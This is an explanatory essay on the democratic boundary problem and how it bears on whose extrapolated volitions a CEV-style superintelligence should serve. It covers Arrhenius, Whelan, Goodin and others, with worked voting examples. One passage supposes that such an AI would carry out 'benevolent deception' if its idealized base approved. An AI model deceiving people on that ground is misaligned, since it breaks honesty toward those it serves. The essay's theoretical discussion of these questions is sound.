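# The democratic boundary problem and the choice of whose idealized values an AI should serve

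## What is the democratic boundary problem, and how does it arise for an AI?

The democratic boundary problem is the question of who should belong to the group that makes a collective decision, and what gives anyone the authority to decide this. Political theorists have mostly discussed it in connection with states, borders and the right to vote. It also arises in AI safety research, where some writers have proposed that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, should do what people would want if they knew more and reasoned better. Whoever builds such a system has to choose which people to include.

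Northern Ireland shows how the problem arises among voters. The territory belongs to the United Kingdom. Unionists want to keep it there, while nationalists want it to join the Republic of Ireland. Members of both camps can sincerely believe that a referendum should settle the dispute, but they then have to decide who votes. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius (2004), in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, pointed out that both could be "dedicated democrats" and still disagree about this. An old-style unionist would regard the whole United Kingdom as the proper electorate, while an Irish nationalist would dismiss that choice as "international gerrymandering", meaning that the electoral boundaries were drawn to fix the result.

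The Good Friday Agreement of 1998 went to two referendums, one in Northern Ireland and one in the Republic of Ireland. Citizens of Great Britain had no vote; their government acted for them. Arrhenius returned to this case in *The Democratic Boundary Problem Reconsidered* and doubted that an old-style unionist could accept the arrangement. He cited an estimate that 96% of Catholics but only 52% of Protestants had supported the agreement. That gap is weak evidence that Protestants objected to the choice of electorate, since a Protestant voter could dislike the agreement's terms without objecting to who voted on them. He also asked about the millions of Irish people who had left the island, partly because of the conflict, and who had no say either.

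An older rule for Northern Ireland, the "consent principle" of 1973, runs into the same difficulty. It rules out any change in the territory's constitutional status without the consent of a majority of its people. According to Democratic Dialogue, a Belfast think tank, many nationalists in the late twentieth century saw the principle as a "unionist veto", while many unionists feared that demographic trends would eventually turn it against them. Both fears concern the principle's choice of electorate. The same opinions can produce opposite majorities depending on whether they are counted within Northern Ireland or across the island.

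### The demos and its boundary

Political theorists call the set of people entitled to take part in a collective decision the *demos*, from the Greek word for the people. Unionists and nationalists disagree about who belongs to the demos, and majority rule cannot settle the matter until someone has decided whose votes to count. The problem also arises in local politics. When Stockholm held a referendum on congestion charges, only residents of the city could vote, and many argued that regular commuters from the suburbs should have had a vote too. Counting the votes correctly could not answer that objection. As Arrhenius insists, a democratic method does not make a decision democratic if the wrong group uses it.

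The question is basic, but it entered the literature late. In 1970 the American political scientist Robert Dahl remarked that the question of who legitimately makes up the people was "almost totally neglected by all the great political philosophers". Arrhenius finds that the remark holds for two well-known definitions of democracy. The economist Joseph Schumpeter defined the democratic method as an arrangement in which individuals gain the power to decide through a competitive struggle for the people's vote, but he left open who the people are. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross made the share of the people who may vote one of the measures of how democratic a system is, but he took the membership of the people as given. A state could therefore get the highest score on this measure by enfranchising every member of a small and badly chosen people. The name "boundary problem" comes from a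 1983 article by Frederick Whelan, who argued that democratic theory cannot solve the problem because a vote on who may vote raises the same question again.

Most theorists who think the problem can be solved favor one of two principles. Under the all-affected principle, everyone whose interests a decision relevantly affects should have influence over it. Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who is bound by a body's laws or subject to its coercive power should have a say in how it uses that power. The two principles can give different results, as in the case of the Barsebäck nuclear plant, on the Swedish coast opposite Copenhagen. An accident there could have harmed Danes, but Swedish law on running the plant did not bind them.

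Fung and Gray (2024) point out in *The All-Affected Principle* that people can influence a decision without voting on it. A person can speak at a council meeting, march in a protest or have a union bargain on her behalf. Influence can also be passive, as when the law requires decision makers to review how a decision will affect other people's interests. Theorists also disagree about how much influence each person should have. Some would give an equal vote to everyone affected above a certain threshold, while others would make influence proportional to what each person has at stake.

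### Extrapolated volition and CEV

An AI could in principle take its orders from an ordinary vote. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky thought this would serve people badly, because their choices often fail to get them what they want. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), he imagines a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his *volition*, as Yudkowsky uses the word, is for box B, and giving him box A would not really help him.

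*Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of the idea on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a more everyday example. Someone asks a friend to bring orange juice from the refrigerator. The friend finds only lemonade and brings that, thinking the person would have asked for lemonade had they known what was inside. The friend has extrapolated by adding a fact to a model of the person's mind and acting on the choice that the changed model predicted. A person's *extrapolated volition* is what they would want if they knew more, reasoned better and understood themselves better.

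Missing facts are the easy case, but the Arbital entry also covers people who have not yet heard the relevant arguments, such as a man who wants revenge but would give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilization. It also covers people who misunderstand themselves. Someone might campaign to ban green shoes out of what feels like goodness of heart, then stop after realizing how much the campaign came from bitterness towards people who wear them.

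Each of these cases takes the helper further from the actual person, and Yudkowsky called this "distance". A volition is at short distance if the person would readily agree with it once somebody explained it, and at long distance if their present self would find it incomprehensible. He advised people to keep to short distances with one another, because they extrapolate unreliably and are too ready to interfere in other people's lives in order to help them. He thought a superintelligence called for different precautions, and he was prepared to let one act at longer distances.

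*Coherent extrapolated volition* (CEV) is his proposal for doing this with all of humanity. A superintelligence would act on the wishes that people's extrapolated volitions have in common. In the 2004 wording, these are the wishes we would share if we "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. Such agreement differs from a majority vote, since a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring something about, and would leave options open where humanity's course was still unpredictable.

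Partway through the same paper, Yudkowsky says it is already obsolete and makes the rules on coherence and influence optional. He worried that a system that always sought compromise would make it too hard for humanity to replace the programmers' first design. That design was meant to find out what people would want in its place, which might be another procedure, a constitution, or no AI of this kind at all. The original text therefore offers only a sketch of how to combine volitions, and Yudkowsky had already begun to take it back.

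The later version of CEV, on Arbital, keeps the core idea but is more cautious about when to try it. A CEV-based superintelligence would do what existing humans would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments as fast as it could, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control, to whatever extent most of them would want the same things. Under those conditions, nearly everyone might object to an AI that turned them into paperclips. They might never agree on pizza toppings, so the AI should leave that choice to them. The entry reserves CEV for builders who are extremely confident that they can align an AI with a very complicated target, and rules it out as a goal for anyone's first attempt. The first advanced AI should instead carry out some limited task, and the people inside a project would agree in advance to attempt CEV with the second. The reasons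 for waiting are practical. CEV calls for open-ended action without supervision, its definition is recursive, and even a phrase like "know more" is hard to specify without introducing value judgments.

More recent writers on AI alignment, the work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend, tend to treat CEV as an ancestor. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists it among the precursors of its own program but does not assume that human flourishing extrapolates to any coherent endpoint. *Position* (2026) objects that CEV is "volitional all the way down", because what humanity would want is its only standard of correctness. If idealized humanity approved of some benevolent deception, the AI would deceive. It follows, though the paper does not say so, that the choice of people matters a great deal. If no standard outside their volitions can show an outcome to be wrong, then none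 can make up for having consulted the wrong people. Yudkowsky did allow for a "Last Judge", who could look at the outcome and stop the AI before it acted, but could not change the outcome to something better.

### From voters to an extrapolation base

The *extrapolation base* is the set of individuals whose volitions the AI extrapolates and combines. By default, it consists of every human being alive at the time. In 2004, Yudkowsky wrote about starting from humanity's billions as they existed then, and denied that programmers deserve a larger vote than anyone else. The Arbital entry also starts from all existing humans with equal weight, and explicitly includes very young children and members of uncontacted tribes who have never heard of AI. Its main argument for drawing the line there is that the rule is simple and people could agree on it.

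A reader's comment below the entry gives reason to doubt that they would. The commenter imagines Alice, who wants equal weight for each living person, and Bob, who wants it for every creature whose volition an AI could plausibly extrapolate. Carol, who is rich, would weight people by their current influence in the world. Dennis would count all humans who have ever lived, and Evelyn, who has many children, would give weight to future generations. All five could accept extrapolation as the right method and still disagree about whose values should count, and by how much, just as the unionist and the nationalist accept the referendum but cannot agree on who should vote.

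Yudkowsky saw that programmers who defer to humanity are still making a choice: "The decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." He thought that programmers who tried one design after another until they found one that suited them especially well would be gerrymandering, the same word Arrhenius's nationalist uses.

Other papers raise the question of membership for AI without relying on extrapolation. *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020) considers having people vote to endorse principles for AI, and whether the vote should represent individuals or states. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) describes an approach in which the relevant stakeholders, for instance everyone whom an AI's alignment affects directly or indirectly, determine the constraints on its behavior. This is close to the all-affected principle, with an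 AI in place of a government. In both papers, people take part in an actual procedure, whereas CEV requires nobody to do anything. Going from voters to people whose wishes a machine works out for itself is a bigger step, and it rests on three pairings.

| | In a democracy | In an AI that follows CEV |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | The demos | The extrapolation base |
| How each person counts | A vote | A weight in the aggregation of volitions |
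| What comes out | A law | The AI's action |

Some of this comes from Yudkowsky himself, who writes of extending citizenship to chimpanzees and of a selfish 80% of humanity that might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. The idea that the pairs form a system, so that an argument about who should vote becomes an argument about whose values to extrapolate, is an inference from the two bodies of writing. That correspondence still needs to be tested, and each pair gives some reason to doubt it.

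Arrhenius confines his main question about the demos to people who are politically competent and able to take part. He sets aside those who could only be represented by proxies, such as small children, future generations and animals. This division has no obvious use for an extrapolation base, because the AI acts as proxy for everyone in it, and a professor takes no more part than an infant does.

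The analogy between a vote and a weight seems even weaker. A voter knows how she voted, but someone in the base may never learn what the AI took her to want, and might reject it if she did. Her position is less like voting than like the passive influence that Fung and Gray describe, where others must take her interests into account.

A law needs people to carry it out and others to tolerate it. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, a forum post about AIs that serve a group, argues that in ordinary politics nobody can suddenly start oppressing a 49% minority without risking losses of their own. A narrow majority that only slightly favors persecution will not vote for it if the result is civil war. A superintelligence acting for the majority could remove that deterrent. If so, exclusion from the base might be much worse than exclusion from an electorate, since people without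 a vote can still strike, riot or leave.

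## Can any procedure decide its own membership?

A referendum on who should vote needs an electorate of its own. Before its referendum on congestion charges, Stockholm could have held a preliminary one on whether commuters from the suburbs should take part, but it would first have had to decide whether they could vote in that. If the city had left them out, they would have had the same complaint as before, and if it had let them in, residents might have objected that it had conceded the point in advance. Another referendum could have settled who voted in the preliminary one, but the city would have had to decide who could vote in it too.

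Frederick Whelan made this argument in his 1983 article as an objection to the all-affected principle, which says that the people a decision affects ought to make it. Before they can vote, someone has to determine who they are, and that choice will largely determine the result. A democrat should therefore want that choice to be democratic too. By the same principle, the people it affects ought to make it, but someone first has to determine who those people are. Whelan called this "a regression from which no procedural escape is possible", in a passage that Arrhenius quotes at length.

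The regress argument works against any rule of membership, not just the all-affected principle, provided that a group has to adopt the rule democratically before it can count. It shows that voting cannot be what makes an electorate the right one, because the first vote in any series has an electorate that nobody voted on. It does not show that any particular electorate is the wrong one.

Whelan argued that democracy is a way for a group to make decisions, so it presupposes a group and cannot be used to form one. He concluded that democratic theory "cannot itself provide any solution" to disputes about boundaries, and hoped that admitting this would temper the claim that democracy is the sole foundation of legitimate government. Robert Dahl similarly thought that even careful reasoning from democratic principles would not produce a definite answer.

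Later writers have restated the difficulty without the series of votes. In *Does Democratic Legitimacy Have a Boundary Problem?*, Rodin summarizes the political theorist Arash Abizadeh's version, in which democratic legitimacy refers back to the people over whom democratic power is exercised, so the legitimate outcome of a decision is also its precondition. Rodin, who defends a realist position inspired by the philosopher Bernard Williams, objects that this makes legitimacy an undesirably open-ended question.

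### Ideals and methods

Arrhenius replies that Whelan confuses democracy as a *normative ideal*, a standard for judging institutions, with democracy as a *decision method*, a procedure for making decisions. He illustrates the difference with utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize people's well-being. Critics often object that nobody can work out all the consequences of an action before taking it, and that people who tried would often choose badly. That is a good reason not to use utilitarianism as a decision method, but it could still be the correct standard. People who accept it might do best to keep their promises, obey the law and check these rules against the standard when they have time to think.

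If democracy is a decision method, people adopt it to serve some ideal, and that ideal should determine who takes part. A utilitarian would distribute votes in whatever way produced the most well-being. A follower of John Rawls would want the franchise that best protects basic liberties, equal opportunity and the interests of the worst off. Whelan is right that the method cannot determine its own membership, but on this view it doesn't need to, because the ideal does.

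If democracy is itself an ideal, it needs its own membership rule. Arrhenius thinks the most promising version is an ideal of fairly distributed power, with the all-affected principle as its rule. Who belongs to the demos then depends on what people have at stake in a decision and on a theory of which stakes matter. Whelan objected that the principle would require a new electorate for every decision. Arrhenius agrees that this makes it useless as an everyday method, but we can still use an ideal to rank workable arrangements even if we can't put the ideal into practice.

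Arrhenius accuses Whelan of begging the question by assuming that a prior democratic decision has to determine who is affected. Arrhenius sees no reason to accept this. No utilitarian, he says, tries to discover what well-being is by asking which definition would maximize it, and no democratic theorist has thought that the truth of her theory depends on how many people believe it. Which theory of democracy is correct is an "epistemic question" that people settle by weighing evidence and arguments.

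The reply is not circular as far as it goes. A standard can be correct without anyone having voted for it, so Whelan has not shown that the all-affected principle is logically impossible.

### Who judges the argument?

People still have to act on some view about which standard is correct, and they disagree. Arrhenius would test an ideal by *reflective equilibrium*, which means adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. These are "our considered judgments", so it matters who "we" are. Schumpeter based his definition of democracy on how people around him used the word, and in a footnote Arrhenius credits Julia Mosquera with noticing that one could ask whose usage counted. The same question applies to Arrhenius's own test. A unionist and a nationalist could each reach a stable fit between principles and judgments and still want different electorates.

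*Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* (2017) grants that people start from different moral fixed points, but denies that a theory has to justify its own starting point. Rawls starts from a government's duty to treat citizens with equal respect, then asks what principles people would choose in an "original position", where they do not know their own place in society. Nobody thinks his theory is incomplete because the original position does not prove that duty. The comparison is fair, and it shows that democratic theory has no special problem here. But it is less help to two people with different starting points who have to share one electorate.

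Whelan's question could be about what makes a membership rule correct or about who has the authority to impose one. Arrhenius answers the first question and addresses the second only in a footnote. He points out there that if a principle could be justly introduced only by a democratic decision, nobody could ever have been justified in bringing democracy to an undemocratic country. Some first steps must therefore be legitimate without a vote. We would still need a way to choose between first steps when two sincere founders propose different ones.

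The answer also depends heavily on the choice of ideal. Epistemic democrats value democracy because it tends to reach correct decisions, and Arrhenius accepts that they would include people based on their competence, regardless of what they had at stake. Sarah Song appeals to the values underlying democracy and concludes that the state should bound the demos. *Who Should Decide?* (2024) adopts Arrhenius's distinction but doubts that any single principle follows from it, because democratic institutions serve several values at once, including equality, peace and security.

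Its example is a university department hiring a lecturer. The whole department could vote, which would give everyone a stake in the new colleague but might produce deadlock if the department is divided. A small committee, perhaps with outside experts, would be quicker. According to the chapter, each arrangement is defensible, depending on the department. If that is right, even people who agree completely on the values may be left with several acceptable electorates. Argument narrows the choice, but someone still has to pick from those that remain, and Whelan's question about who decides applies to that choice too.

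### Does the regress end when everyone is included?

In a footnote to his early paper, Arrhenius offered a quicker solution to the regress, which he wrote "has an obvious end: when everybody is included". If a series of votes ever reached an electorate of everyone, nobody could object to being left out.

He later withdrew the claim and credited the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz with the objection. Nothing guarantees that each step brings in more people. The people with something at stake in Stockholm's congestion charge might be the city's residents and commuters. The same people might be the only ones with a stake in who votes on the charge, and in who votes on that. The series could then go on forever without adding anyone from Luleå, in the far north. Each group could also hand the next decision to a smaller one, or the series could go in circles. For example, if two people each think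 the other should decide everything, whichever one is put in charge passes the decision to the other, who passes it back.

Someone could skip the series and start with everyone. Abizadeh defends something close to this in *On the Demos and Its Kin* (2012), where he argues that the demos is in principle unbounded. But that is a substantive view about who belongs, so it needs its own defense. *Democratic Theory, the Boundary Problem, and Global Reform* points out that exclusion is not wrong in itself. A university does no wrong when it turns down applicants whose research does not fit its priorities. "Everyone" is also ambiguous. In the dispute described earlier, Alice counts living people, while Bob counts every creature with a volition. And an electorate of everyone can vote to exclude some of its members, so the series would not necessarily end there.

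Arrhenius kept a more modest role for universal inclusion. Because reasonable people will disagree about what it takes to be "relevantly affected", he suggests that one might hold a single vote on that question and use the answer in all later decisions. He says that "intuitively" this vote should involve everyone, but since it could never take place, he treats it as an ideal to approximate, like the hypothetical agreements in Hobbes, Locke and Kant. The suggestion fits awkwardly with his reply to Whelan. If the meaning of "relevantly affected" is a matter for argument, a vote cannot make one answer correct. A vote could give an answer authority among people who disagree, but then it matters again who votes, and he supports including everyone only with an intuition.

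### Influence over other people's votes

Arrhenius also considers a regress that can begin after everyone knows who the voters are. Suppose your vote will decide between two options, and I have an interest in the result. The all-affected principle implies that I should have some influence over the choice. But how you vote also affects me, so perhaps I should have influence over that too. Perhaps we should all vote on how you should vote, then on how to vote in *that* vote, and so on.

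His first answer is that people have a fundamental interest in deciding their own vote, as they do in freedom of speech. Others may try to persuade them, but the decision is theirs. He puts more weight on a second answer, which uses an example with three people, Ada, Bo and Cy. The numbers measure how well each person does under each option.

| | Ada | Bo | Cy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1 | 1 | 0 |
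| Option B | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Ada, Bo and Cy each have one unit at stake, so each gets one vote. Bo votes for A and Cy for B, so Ada's vote decides. Now suppose all three vote on how Ada should vote. Whichever option they tell her to choose will win, so they are again choosing between A and B. The people and their stakes haven't changed, so each should have the same influence as before, and Ada and Bo again outvote Cy. Further rounds would only reproduce the original choice, and Arrhenius concludes that the regress is spurious.

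The argument works because the table already lists the people and what each has at stake. It therefore cannot be used against Whelan's regress, which is about who belongs in the table.

### Could extrapolated volitions choose their own base?

Neither Whelan nor Arrhenius discusses AI in these papers, so applying their arguments to an extrapolation base is an inference. Yudkowsky faces a related problem with CEV. He wanted its first version, which he called the *initial dynamic*, to ask humanity what should replace it. But he wrote that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum", so programmers have to write a first version that works well enough to answer the question.

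A similar circularity appears within a single person. Yudkowsky wanted a person's volition to reflect only the desires that the person would want it to reflect. Before working out Fred's volition, the AI would therefore ask whether Fred wants a certain desire included. Some version of Fred has to answer, and his answer may depend on that desire.

Whelan's regress goes back from each electorate to the one that should have chosen it. Yudkowsky's procedure avoids an infinite regress by starting with a base that the programmers have chosen and letting that base choose its successor, but the result may depend on the programmers' choice. One might hope to remove that dependence by looking for a *self-endorsing base*, whose members, once extrapolated, would approve exactly that membership.

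An example with five people shows why this may not be enough. Suppose that, after extrapolation, persons 1 and 2 want the base to be {1,2}, while persons 3, 4 and 5 want it to include all five. Each base chooses its successor by majority vote.

| Starting base | Votes for {1,2} | Votes for all five | Next base |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 2 | 0 | {1,2} |
| {1,2,3} | 2 | 1 | {1,2} |
| {1,3,4} | 1 | 2 | all five |
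| {1,2,3,4} | 2 | 2 | tie |
| All five | 2 | 3 | all five |

The members of {1,2} endorse that base by 2 to 0, and the members of the full base endorse theirs by 3 to 2. Both bases are stable, so we cannot use self-endorsement to choose between them. The base {1,2,3} is unstable because persons 1 and 2 outvote person 3 and remove her. This illustrates Rabinowicz's point, since a step that might have added people removes one instead.

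Choosing the base whose members agree most would break the tie in favor of {1,2}, but that base is unanimous only because it leaves out everyone who would object. Counting starting points favors the full base instead. Of the 31 bases that five people can form, 16 lead to the full base, 6 lead to {1,2}, and 9 end in a tie. This result assumes that three of the five favor inclusion. If three had wanted to exclude the other two, most starting points would have favored exclusion.

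CEV might not count votes this way, since it also considers how strongly people feel. Suppose persons 1 and 2 care twice as much as the others do. The full base then chooses to replace itself with {1,2} by a weighted vote of 4 to 3, which leaves {1,2} as the only self-endorsing base. Yudkowsky's rule favoring prevention over action might stop this, but only if the programmers kept it.

Requiring unanimity would protect person 3 in the base {1,2,3}, since she could veto her own removal. Persons 1 and 2 could also veto admitting 4 and 5. Of the 31 possible bases, 22 would never change, including many that none of their members wanted. Yudkowsky worried about this kind of inertia in compulsory compromise. The programmers would have to choose the voting rule as well as the first base, and letting the base choose the rule would raise the same problem again.

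All of this assumes that people would still disagree about membership after extrapolation. If everyone who knew enough and reasoned well would want the full base, then persons 1 and 2 would want it too, and any starting group would choose it. Yudkowsky allowed that some moral argument might persuade anyone with an open mind, and he expected CEV to find it if it existed, though he doubted that it did. The forum post *In favour of a selective CEV initial dynamic* favors starting from a smaller group, a choice that would matter much less if people converged in this way. But agreement within the group would not be evidence that everyone converges, because persons 1 and 2 would agree with each other whether or not the other three agreed with them. To find out, the AI would have to extrapolate the outsiders as well, and if they disagreed, it would need some further reason to give their wishes weight.

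Arbital offers one such reason. If Alice wants the AI to follow only her volition, she has to persuade Carol, Dennis and Evelyn that it is closer to theirs than Bob's is. They might as well all agree to extrapolate everyone's volition, which the entry calls the "obvious Schelling point", an option people can expect one another to settle on. This is a good argument for Alice as long as she needs the others' cooperation, but persons 1 and 2 do not need anyone else to agree if they already control the machine.

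## Who counts as affected when the decision has not yet been made?

The all-affected principle would give persons 3, 4 and 5 a claim against the two people who control the machine. The machine's actions will change the lives of all three, whether or not anyone needs their consent. But to use the principle, we have to know whom a decision will affect before anyone makes it, because they can't take part afterwards.

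The earliest formulations Arrhenius knows of are by Robert Dahl and Carl Cohen, from around 1970. In Dahl's version, everyone affected by a government's decisions has a right to participate in that government. This assumes that a government already exists, and it moves from being affected by some of its decisions to participating in the government as a whole. The Barsebäck plant put people in Copenhagen at risk, but Dahl's wording does not settle whether they should also have had a say in Swedish schools.

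Under Whelan's version, the people affected by "a particular law, policy, or decision" have "a voice" in making it. That would keep Danes out of decisions about Swedish schools. But a voice could be a vote, a veto or a hearing, and Whelan's wording does not specify how large an effect must be to count. The political theorist Robert Goodin writes that "all affected interests should have a say". Because he refers to interests and not people, someone else could speak for an interest whose owner cannot vote. His phrase does not specify which interests matter.

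None of these wordings excludes people the decision does not affect. *Who Should Decide?* states the principle as covering "all and only" those affected. In *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015), the philosopher Eerik Lagerspetz similarly gives competent adults an equal right to take part if and only if the decision is likely to affect their interests significantly. His version is more exact, but whether a decision is likely to affect someone can depend on which option wins.

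### When the outcome determines who should have voted

The simplest reading is that a decision affects the people whose situation it actually changes. Lagerspetz shows the problem with this reading through a case in which one option would significantly change only A's situation and the other only B's. A alone should then decide if the first option is chosen, and B alone if the second is, so we cannot know who is entitled to choose until someone has chosen.

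An example that Arrhenius invented to criticize existing borders has the same structure. In it, the US government plans to resume atmospheric nuclear tests. It could hold them in Nevada, where the fallout would harm only Americans, or near the Mexican border, where the wind would carry the fallout into Mexico and harm only Mexicans. Americans hold a referendum and choose the border. If only people actually affected by the outcome may vote, the Americans had no right to vote, because the outcome did not harm them. If Mexicans had voted instead, they would presumably have chosen Nevada, and then only Americans would have had the right to vote. A joint electorate fails too, because one of the two nations will always turn out to be unaffected.

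The problem changes if people want the thing they are voting on. Suppose a hospital could be built at one of two sites, one serving only Americans and the other only Mexicans. If only Americans vote, they pick their own site, and because the outcome affects only them, they were right to decide alone. The same would be true if only Mexicans voted. Two rival electorates therefore pass the test that none could pass in the fallout case, much as two bases endorsed themselves in the five-person example.

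Decisions to do nothing raise a further problem. Lagerspetz points out that standard accounts of causation do not treat non-events as links in a causal chain. On those accounts, a government that decided against building flood defenses would have affected nobody, and the people living by the river would have had no claim to be heard.

### Goodin's possibilist reading

Goodin responded to the incoherence in a 2007 article, *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*. He first asks why electorates usually follow territory or shared history, and answers that people who live close together tend to affect one another's interests. If so, the electorate should depend on whose interests are affected, and territory is only a rough guide to that. Including only the people bound by a law is not enough either, because a government's fishing quota binds only its own fishermen but affects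 foreign ones too.

To avoid the incoherence, Goodin replaces actual effects with possible ones. He argues that an electorate should include everyone whom any possible outcome would make better or worse off than the status quo. In Lagerspetz's case, that means both A and B, whichever option wins. But the possible outcomes depend on the agenda. Someone had to decide that Americans would vote on whether to hold the tests in Nevada or at the border, rather than on whether to hold them at all. Goodin therefore argues that people also have a claim to vote on "any proposal for proposals". Once we allow for every possible agenda, hardly anyone is left out. Lagerspetz explains that any dollar or hour spent on one purpose could have gone to another, so everyone in the world has a potential interest in how it is used.

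Goodin accepts this consequence and writes that, in principle, we should "give virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere in ...". *Democratically Binding* (Goodin 2011) restates this possibilist reading as covering everyone who will probably be affected by "any possible decision arising out of any possible agenda". Here "probably" means only that the effect must be likely if the decision is made, however unlikely the decision itself is. A town council would have to count farmers in Malawi as affected even if it had never considered giving them its road budget.

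A single worldwide electorate would at least answer Whelan's objection that the principle requires a new electorate for every decision. But Goodin does not think it is feasible, and he allows that it might even be wrong to pursue it while people's empathy is so limited. His 2007 article suggests falling back on international law to compensate people harmed by decisions they had no part in.

Many people would treat a vote for everyone on everything as a *reductio ad absurdum*, a sign that one of the premises is wrong. Lagerspetz does not go that far. He thinks Goodin has found the only coherent reading of the principle, but that this reading makes it useless for its original purpose, which was to help theorists draw boundaries. On Goodin's reading, the ideal has no boundaries, but every workable arrangement needs some, and we cannot use the principle to decide where to put them.

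Goodin says we should come as close to the ideal as we can, but Lagerspetz replies that this requires a measure of closeness. Whatever makes a vote of all humanity impractical may also rule out a national vote, so we can't assume that a national vote is the next best option and a local one the third. If closeness has several dimensions, the ranking could even be circular, with C closer than D in one respect, D closer than E in another, and E closer than C in a third. Utilitarians avoid this problem because they have a single quantity to maximize. Lagerspetz concludes that Arrhenius cannot defend the all-affected principle by comparing it with utilitarianism.

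The objection is a bigger problem for Goodin than for Arrhenius. If nearly every decision possibly affects nearly everyone, the principle gives us almost no basis for comparing two electorates except their size. With a version that measured how much each person had at stake, we could judge which exclusions were worse.

### Arrhenius's stakes reading

In 2009, the political theorist David Miller posed a dilemma for the principle's defenders. Suppose group X must choose between two policies, one that harms group Y and one that doesn't affect it. We can't tell whether Y belongs in the demos until we know which policy will win, and that is circular because the demos makes the choice. If we avoid the circle by including everyone who might possibly be affected, the demos expands to include every human being.

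Arrhenius answers with numbers, which measure how each group fares under each policy.

| | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 10 | −10 |
| Policy 2 | 5 | 0 |

Miller compares each policy with how things were before. Policy 2 leaves Y at 0, so it seems not to affect Y. Arrhenius compares the policies with each other. Y is 10 units better off under policy 2 than under policy 1 whichever policy wins, so we can count Y as affected before anyone votes. Miller described the choice as X's, but X has only 5 units at stake and Y has 10.

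With more than two options, we need a rule for which difference to use. The philosopher Torbjörn Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle* (2007), suggests taking the largest. If *O* is the set of options and *v*(*o*) is the value of option *o* for a given person, then

stake = max *v*(*o*) − min *v*(*o*), for all *o* in *O*.

On the stakes reading, a decision affects a person if this number is above zero. The formula does not depend on which option wins, so the circularity disappears.

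The comparison is also a problem for Lagerspetz, who takes it to be obvious that only harms can give people a right to take part. Both policies leave X better off than before, so if harm means a loss from the status quo, X has no right to vote on policies designed for its benefit. One could reply that policy 2 harms X by leaving it with 5 fewer units than it could have had, but this is equivalent to the stakes reading.

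Arrhenius calls the other half of the dilemma a false dichotomy. We can include people who have something at stake in the choice being made and leave out those who would have had something at stake in a different choice. Or we could count possible stakes but weight people's influence by how probable those stakes are, which would give most people almost no influence on most decisions.

### Who says what the options are?

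On the stakes reading, who counts as affected depends on what is in *O*, and people often disagree about that. Two of Arrhenius's examples show why this matters. He says that people in Luleå should normally have little say over whether Stockholm runs more buses to a suburb, but that they arguably should have some influence, as taxpayers, over whether state revenue subsidizes Stockholm's transport. Both examples could concern the same buses. If the only options are more buses or fewer, at no cost to the state, people in Luleå have nothing at stake. They do have a stake if another option is to spend state money elsewhere in Sweden.

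Whoever controls the agenda can also use it to remove someone's stake. Suppose X wants Y out of the electorate. X replaces policy 2 with policy 3, which gives X 7 and Y −10. Y now gets −10 under either policy, so the stakes reading excludes Y from a decision that is certain to leave it 10 units worse off than before. In the fallout example, the US government could choose the Mexican border as the test site and hold a vote only on whether to test in April or May. If the fallout is the same in both months, Mexicans have no stake in the vote. Miller's comparison with the status quo would include them.

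Arrhenius replies that withdrawing policy 2 was itself a decision, in which Y had 10 units at stake. He treats control over the agenda as a form of influence, so X can violate the principle by keeping that control to itself. But to apply the principle to the choice of agenda, we need to know which agendas were open to X, and people can disagree about that too. We could count only the agendas that the law allows, those that X has the money and support for, or any that are physically possible. The more agendas we count, the closer we get to Goodin's electorate of virtually everyone.

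Weighting stakes by probability reduces the problem but does not solve it. If policy 2 has a 10% chance of returning to the agenda, we might give Y an expected stake of 1 unit, instead of the 10 or 0 it would get under a fixed list of options. But that chance depends on what X intends, so X could reduce Y's influence just by firmly resolving never to consider policy 2 again.

Lagerspetz similarly objects that schemes for matching people's influence to their interests assume everyone already knows the issues, the interests involved and the size of the effects, when these are a large part of what politics is about. Arrhenius's numerical answer to Miller is complete if the options are fixed, but when the options are in dispute, the stakes reading can't be applied until some other authority fixes them.

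### What would a superintelligence put at stake?

None of these writers applies the argument to AI, so the rest of this comparison is an inference. The dispute between the two readings matters less for a superintelligence, because so many actions would actually be open to it. It could kill any living person or greatly improve that person's life. Everyone alive therefore has a large stake in what it does, even if we set aside unlikely agendas, so both readings include them.

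This supports Arbital's default base of all existing humans, though not yet its choice of equal weights. Including everyone is also more practical in CEV than in an election, because CEV doesn't require organizing a worldwide vote. Lagerspetz's objection that Goodin's reading abolishes boundaries has less force if no boundary between living people is needed.

The same reasoning extends beyond humans, since a superintelligence's options would differ in value for chimpanzees too. Lagerspetz's limit to competent adults would exclude chimpanzees, but it suits an extrapolation base no better than Arrhenius's similar limit did.

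For an AI with narrower powers, such as the limited one Arbital recommends building first, the two readings again give different answers. If its task were to schedule Stockholm's buses, we would still have to ask whether people in Luleå had anything at stake.

We should also distinguish what the AI does from what its builders decide. Suppose a company considers building a superintelligence and then decides against it. That decision affected nobody if we judge by actual effects, since it changed nothing. On the stakes reading, it affected everybody, because building the system would have made a great difference to them.

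If people's extrapolated volitions would all converge, the AI would act the same way whichever base its builders chose. Each of us would have a great deal at stake in what the AI did, but no stake in who belonged to the base. People might still resent being left out, perhaps rightly, but the stakes reading would not explain why unless it counted membership itself as valuable.

### People whose existence depends on the decision

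Future people are a problem for the principle that everyone affected by a decision should take part in it. As Tännsjö states the problem, our political decisions affect future people, who cannot take part in them, so the principle is wrong, or at least utopian. He thinks that including only the affected people who are available would not help, because it might bias the decision in their favor: "if we cannot include all, it might be better to include none!"

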